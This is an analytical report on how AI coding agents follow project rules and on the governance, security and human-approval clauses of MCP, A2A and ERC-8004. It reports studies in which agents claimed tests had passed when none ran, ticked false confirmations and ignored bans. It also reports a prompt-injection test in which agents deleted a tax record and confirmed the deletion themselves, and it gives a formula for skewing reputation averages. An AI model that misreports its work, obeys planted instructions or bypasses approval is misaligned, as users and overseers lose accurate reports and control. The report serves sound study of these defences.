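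Both benchmarks are simulations, but Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 real projects with files such as AGENTS.md. They wrote scripts that could check 2,053 individual instructions against the commits. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8 percent of the relevant commits, but they followed most instructions either every time (54.4 percent) or never (37.3 percent).

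This is useful evidence because the tools normally load these files automatically, so failing to find the file cannot explain most of the breaches. But the individual results are rough, because half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant commits, and when one of the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts, only 71 percent tested the instruction correctly. The study also covers rules on AI contributions less than ordinary development instructions, many of which an agent might have followed without the file.

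Maintainers also receive work from people who may have used an agent and hidden it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examines 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as AI slop in 76 popular projects. Only 13.9 percent disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked. In 141 cases, the maintainer cited a breach of the project's AI policy as a reason for marking or closing the pull request.

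Those figures are weak evidence about AI contributions in general. Maintainers had already judged these submissions to be bad, and a careful contributor who disclosed using AI would be unlikely to appear among them. Some of the projects may not have required disclosure, and two projects account for about 42 percent of the sample. In 117 cases the maintainer's only stated reason was that the work looked AI-generated, so some of those contributors may not have used AI.

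### Rules written for machines

AGENTS.md is ordinary prose, which an agent may misread and a program cannot easily check. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* proposes a more structured file, the Agent Governance Manifest, where a project lists which parts of its code are risky, what evidence a change to each part needs and who must approve it. The contributor's agent uses the list to prepare the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change.

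Suppose a project marks its login code as high-risk and requires a security test and a named person responsible for any change to it. An agent that edits the login code would label the change high-risk, attach the test result and ask its user to confirm responsibility. If there were no test result, the submission would list it as missing, and the maintainer could send the change back without reading the code.

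None of the 50 GitHub projects audited for the proposal had a project-wide arrangement of this kind. In a test with 15 people, reviewers identified the exact risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. In a separate trial, 15 participants prepared 45 packages, and 41 passed a strict format check.

The test shows that reviewers find information more easily when it is written in a fixed place, but not that the information will be true when nobody is supervising the agent. In the benchmark by Yang, He and Zhou, some agents wrote that all tests had passed when the log showed no such test. An agent could make the same false claim in a structured file. The format is therefore most useful for items that a program can check against something other than the agent's own account.

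Structured files would also not remove the conflict over bans. A file could state in one clear line that a project accepts no AI contributions, but the agents in the benchmark already received messages at least that clear.

### Which checks must sit outside the agent

Verification rules are the easiest to enforce from outside, because a project can run the tests itself. Voria and colleagues point out that an instruction to run a linter, a program that looks for style errors, leaves no trace in the finished files. A project that needs the linter can run it on its own servers and ignore what the agent reports. When a check fails, a program can also reply with the name of the broken rule, roughly as the feedback message did in the benchmark.

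A project can check whether a submission includes an AI disclosure, but it is much harder to check whether the disclosure is true, or whether one is missing that should be there. *AgenTag* (2026) describes a program that detects undisclosed AI authorship from the text of a pull request with a score of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. Suppose such a program judges 85 percent of both human and AI submissions correctly, and 20 of a project's 100 submissions come from AI. It will catch 17 of the 20 AI submissions and wrongly flag 12 of the 80 human ones, so about two in five of its flags will be false. That may be good enough to decide which submissions to ask about, but not to ban people.

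To enforce bans, Yang, He and Zhou recommend an automatic block on merging, a required human review or a bot that closes AI-written pull requests. All three are ways of refusing contributions, which maintainers already do, and an automatic version must first recognise which work is AI-written.

The companies that make coding tools could act earlier, because the tool controls which commands an agent can run. It could look up the project's policy and withhold the command that opens a pull request until the user has seen any ban. Until then, the patch would stay on the user's computer and take none of the maintainers' time. Yang, He and Zhou argue that no check inside the tool can make an agent give up work it has finished, but withholding the command would not require the agent to do so.

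Some rules require an agent to hand a step over to a person. Agents often work under their user's own account, so a project cannot tell from the account whether the person or the agent took that step. A ticked checkbox also proves little, because agents have ticked boxes confirming things that were false. A project that needs a human decision can require approval from a second person whose account the agent cannot access.

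## Do shared protocols for AI agents bind the companies that adopt them?

Volunteer maintainers write many of the AGENTS.md files that companies' agents are supposed to follow. In the main protocols for agents, AI companies wrote many of the rules for their own products. These protocols specify how an agent connects to tools, databases and other agents. Some also contain safety rules, such as letting a person refuse an action, so a company can face both coordination rules and restraint rules in the same document.

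### How the Model Context Protocol works

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Before that, a company whose assistant needed to read calendars and search databases had to write separate code for each service. Under MCP, a calendar company runs a program called a server, which lists tools such as "find event" and "move event" and the information each one needs. Any application that supports MCP can show this list to its model. If a user asks to postpone a meeting, the model picks "move event", the application sends the request in a standard format, and the server moves the meeting.

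Most developers don't write these messages themselves. They use official software development kits (SDKs), which contain ready-made code for the protocol. In July 2026 the maintainers reported on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog that the main kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the number of developers is far smaller. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in MCP's official registry of servers.

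### Who can change it

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, created the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over MCP and AGENTS.md. Its founding contributors were Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Bloomberg joined them in the top membership tier (InfoQ, 2025).

Paying members get no votes on the Model Context Protocol itself. Under its governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Core maintainers have come from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon as well as Anthropic.

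A change to the protocol starts as a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced in July 2025. Anyone may submit one, as with Ethereum's improvement proposals, but a maintainer has to sponsor it. The leader of a working group may close a proposal that doesn't fit the group's plans, and its author can appeal. The core maintainers vote on proposals at meetings every two weeks.

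In December 2026 MCP had six core maintainers and two lead maintainers, who also belong to the core group. The lead maintainers are Den Delimarsky and David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP at Anthropic. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, which need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects. This gives them about as much power over MCP as Torvalds has over Linux, and much more than the chair of a working group has at the IETF.

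### Why companies follow the message format

On 28 July 2026 the maintainers released a version that was incompatible with older software. It removed the opening exchange in which an application and a server identified themselves, and the session that followed. Each request now carries the protocol's version number and details of the application, so any machine in a group can answer it. The four main SDKs supported the new version the same day, and GitHub (2026) had updated its server five days earlier.

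Developers whose software depended on sessions had to rewrite parts of it. But many had asked for the change, because the old design was hard to run across many machines, and the SDKs continued to support older software. A company that refused to update would eventually be unable to connect its product to other people's. The format is therefore a coordination rule like ERC-20, and its wide adoption is weak evidence that MCP can make a company give up something it wants.

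### What the safety clauses require

MCP uses MUST and SHOULD as IETF standards do. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) classified the 275 clauses of a mid-2025 version. Of these, 59 (21.5 percent) were unconditional MUSTs, 78 were MUSTs that applied only in some circumstances, and the other 138 were weaker.

The clause on human approval is one of the weaker ones. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and that applications SHOULD ask for confirmation. The specification's overview page uses a stricter word, stating that applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case, and the same page says such words have their special meaning only in capitals.

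The maintainers acknowledge on that page that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. A server receives the same message whether the user clicked "Allow" or was never asked, so it can't refuse requests that nobody approved.

Companies neglect parts of the format as well as the safety clauses. In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the official Python and TypeScript SDKs with the specification. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in MCP's own test suite, yet the researchers confirmed 13 gaps in the Python SDK and 19 in the TypeScript one. For example, the specification limits one setting to values between 0 and 1, but the Python SDK accepted 1001. All 32 public servers they tested also accepted badly formed web addresses in two fields. These errors seldom stop a connection from working, so developers have little reason to notice them.

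Yang and colleagues searched ten official SDKs for omitted clauses and reported 1,270, nearly all of which they considered exploitable. One is a recommendation that servers notify applications when their list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sent this notice but the Python SDK did not, so a server using the Python SDK could change its tools without the application knowing. But a dishonest server could suppress the notice whichever SDK it used, so "exploitable" seems too strong for some of these gaps. The method also had a false positive rate of about 14 percent, though MCP's maintainers acknowledged 20 of the researchers' 26 reports.

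### Servers without a login

A remote MCP server can give access to someone's email or company database, so it matters who may connect. The first version of MCP had no login rules for remote servers. In March 2025 the maintainers added a scheme based on OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, and they revised it in June and November.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers by searching the internet and contacting each candidate. Of these, 40.55 percent offered their tools without any login, 30.45 percent used OAuth, and 29 percent relied on fixed passwords or keys.

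The 40 percent figure is not a violation rate, because authorization is optional under MCP, according to IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026). A server that only gives weather forecasts, for example, may not need it. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that exposed more than 5,000 records, including names and addresses.

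The researchers tested the logins of 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one security flaw in each, 325 in all. The most common flaws, in 96.6 percent of the servers, involved a feature that lets an unknown application register itself automatically. They tested only servers with this feature, because others would have required manual registration, so the results may not apply to servers without it. MCP's maintainers began phasing the feature out in July 2026.

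Hosting companies can do more than the specification to make servers require a login. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that every server hosted by Smithery, a company that runs MCP servers for developers, required a login, because Smithery puts its own login system in front of all of them. About 35 percent of the servers hosted elsewhere did not require one. The comparison group was small, apparently about 20 servers, but the explanation is convincing because developers using Smithery never had to decide whether to require a login.

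### Does anyone ask the user?

An MCP tool can delete files, send messages or spend money. An application can ask the user for approval before it passes a model's request to the server. The server can also send a question for the application to show the user, though many applications don't support this.

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) used AI models to classify the code of 1,723 applications on GitHub and checked samples by hand. Of the applications, 81.1 percent used an official SDK, which handles the message format. Only 37.2 percent had a step that stopped a tool call until the user approved it. Most of the others let users switch tools on or off in advance, but 20 percent of all applications had neither control. The sample includes testing tools and other software for developers, where approval may matter less.

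Yao and colleagues studied the default settings of both servers and the products that connect to them. They sampled 1,000 repositories from the official registry and had two AI models classify tools that could do lasting damage. People who checked 60 tools agreed with the models on the type of confirmation in 58 cases. An estimated 90 percent of these potentially damaging tools had no confirmation step on the server. The researchers also traced the code of 41 popular open-source products that connect to servers. By default, 32 had no approval step, including 16 of the 25 applications and all 16 SDKs for building agents.

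Some server developers rely on the application to ask for the user's approval. The makers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned off its confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server, which manages databases, asks the user before deleting one but goes ahead if the application can't display the question. Cline and LibreChat by default neither display such questions nor ask for approval themselves, so when connected to either application, the server deletes the database without anyone confirming. Of all pairings of a damaging tool with one of the 25 applications, 60.7 percent had no enforced human approval.

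The best-known commercial products are more likely to ask for approval by default. When Yao and colleagues added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor, the share without approval fell to 47.5 percent. That is almost exactly the drop expected if all seven ask by default, although the researchers had to rely on those products' documentation. Microsoft's VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI also ask, and OpenAI's Codex CLI asks unless a tool's label marks it as safe. Yet the SDKs that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer to other developers have no approval step by default.

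The compliance condition suggests why a company would follow the clause in one product and not in another. If a company's own assistant deletes a customer's files, the company may lose that customer, so it has some reason to make the assistant ask first even if nobody enforces the rule. When another company builds an agent with an SDK, that company faces the angry customer. Its developers may also want the agent to work overnight, when nobody is there to answer questions. Since companies have their own reasons to ask, the clause may not have changed what any of them did.

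To test what can happen without approval, Yao and colleagues connected agents built with four SDKs to a server that stored notes, and asked each agent to delete one old draft. The list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete a tax record as well. Four of the five inexpensive models deleted the record in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never did. Stronger models might resist more often. Requiring the agent to confirm each deletion helped little, because the models usually supplied the confirmation themselves.

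| Clause | Status in MCP | If a developer ignores it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the required fields in each request | MUST | The request may fail | 81.1% of applications use an official SDK |
| Use valid web addresses in certain fields | Part of the format | Usually nothing visible | All 32 servers tested accepted invalid ones |
| Require a login for remote servers | Optional | Anyone can use the tools | 40.55% of live servers had none |
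| Let a person refuse a tool call | SHOULD | Nothing, until a harmful call | 32 of 41 open-source products had no approval step by default |

Yao and colleagues estimate that if every application asked by default about any tool not labelled safe, the unapproved share would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent, but the share of harmless tools that trigger a question would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. People who see that many questions may stop reading them. Yao and colleagues also suggest letting an application declare that it asks for approval, so that a server could refuse only when nobody had asked. The server would still have to trust the declaration, which could be false.

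### Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to one another. An agent publishes a file called an Agent Card that describes what the agent can do and how to reach it. A travel company's agent could read a hotel agent's card, send that agent a booking task and follow the task until it was finished. Like MCP's message format, A2A's rules for cards and tasks are coordination rules.

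Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. The project's original governance rules gave steering committee seats to named companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, whereas MCP's maintainers serve as individuals.

Neither protocol establishes whether an agent has accepted the terms of the service it is using. *Anumati* (2026) proposes adding an acceptance step to both. A server would publish a usage policy with a digital fingerprint, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed, and each tool would list the clauses that apply to it. For instance, an agent would have to accept a ban on combining personal data before using a tool that analyses customers. In MCP, the proposal puts the policy in the opening exchange, which the maintainers removed in July 2026, so the policy would have to go elsewhere. The proposal would also record only that an agent accepted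 the terms, and the agent could still break them.

### ERC-8004

A company's agent may need to deal with an agent whose owner it doesn't know. ERC-8004 is a proposed Ethereum standard for deciding which agents to trust. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and within days on two related networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Like other ERCs, it needed no one's approval, and it was still a proposal in October, according to *AgentValve* (2026).

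The standard defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores ratings from the agent's customers. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had launched it on any of the three networks by 13 May 2026.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and reputation record up to that date.

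| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| With a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

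By these figures, only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registered agents, or 7 percent, had a valid file that listed any service. More than half of the agents on Ethereum had no file. A few owners registered agents in bulk, and the top 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of Ethereum's agents. Some of these owners were platforms that register agents for their users, so concentrated ownership is not always a sign of abuse.

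Ratings are easy to fake because anyone can create a new account and rate an agent without having used it. The registry blocks an agent's owner from rating it only if the owner uses an account linked to the agent. At the median cost on BNB Smart Chain, 1,000 fake ratings would total about $4.20.

A single rating can also ruin an average, because the registry accepts almost any number. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target t, an attacker submits

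v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

If an agent has nine ratings that average 90, one rating of −310 lowers its average to 50. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Honest users also distort averages, because some rate agents out of 5 and others out of 100, and hundreds of entries on Base recorded an agent's revenue in the rating field.

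The share of coordinated reviewers is less certain than the cost of faking a rating. *AgentValve* flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts had received their first money from the same source. Accounts that a single platform set up for unrelated customers might show the same pattern, so some flagged reviewers may be genuine.

The designers of ERC-8004 expected some of this. They warn against averaging everybody's ratings and expect each user, or a separate service, to choose which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues reply that no system for judging reviewers exists yet. Reviewers may attach proof that they paid the agent, but few do. *AgentValve* proposes limiting how much an agent can receive according to the trust that honest agents have extended to its part of the network, so creating more fake accounts would not help.

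For now, the registry can't restrain agents the way gossip restrained the ranchers of Shasta County, who could not easily change their identities. An agent with bad ratings can register again under a new number. Web Bot Auth, the signature scheme for crawlers, ties a bot to its operator's website, which is harder to replace if the operator is a well-known company.

### Should companies write the rules for their own agents?

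The main argument for company-led standards is that the companies then use them. MCP's maintainers released five versions between November 2024 and July 2026, and large companies built each other's format into their products. Amazon's engineers contributed an extension for long-running tasks, and Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare welcomed the July release. In roughly the same period, the IETF group working on AI preferences missed two deadlines. But that group was trying to settle a dispute between publishers and AI companies, while MCP's main contributors mostly wanted the same thing.

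Outsiders have less influence. Suppose a patients' group worries that agents will delete medical records and wants MCP to require human approval. The group can write a proposal, but a maintainer has to sponsor it, and the people who vote are mostly engineers from companies that build agents. The lead maintainers could then veto it. The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no member can steer the work alone, and the proposal that set up MCP's governance tied membership to individuals partly to prevent one company from taking control. People who use agents but do not build them still have no vote under these safeguards.

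The engineers have a reasonable case against a strict approval rule. It would block overnight jobs when no one is there to give approval, and it might train users to click "Allow" without reading. The protocol also couldn't check whether applications obeyed. But a requirement might still have led SDK makers to turn approval on by default and let other developers turn it off. The gap between the companies' applications and their SDKs suggests that the SDKs need approval on by default more than they need a new technical feature.

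Governments have started to take an interest in these documents. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. One of its three aims is to support community-developed open-source protocols, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Dumbris (2026) reports in *NIST Evaluates MCP for AI Agent Identity Governance* that a NIST draft names MCP as one of five standards under evaluation for identifying agents. Forkast reports that in June the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense published security guidance covering MCP servers.

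None of these documents appears to make any MCP clause compulsory. Dumbris expects the NIST work to influence what federal agencies buy, which would give companies that sell to the government a financial reason to comply. The draft is about identity, so that pressure would probably apply to MCP's login rules before its clause on human approval.
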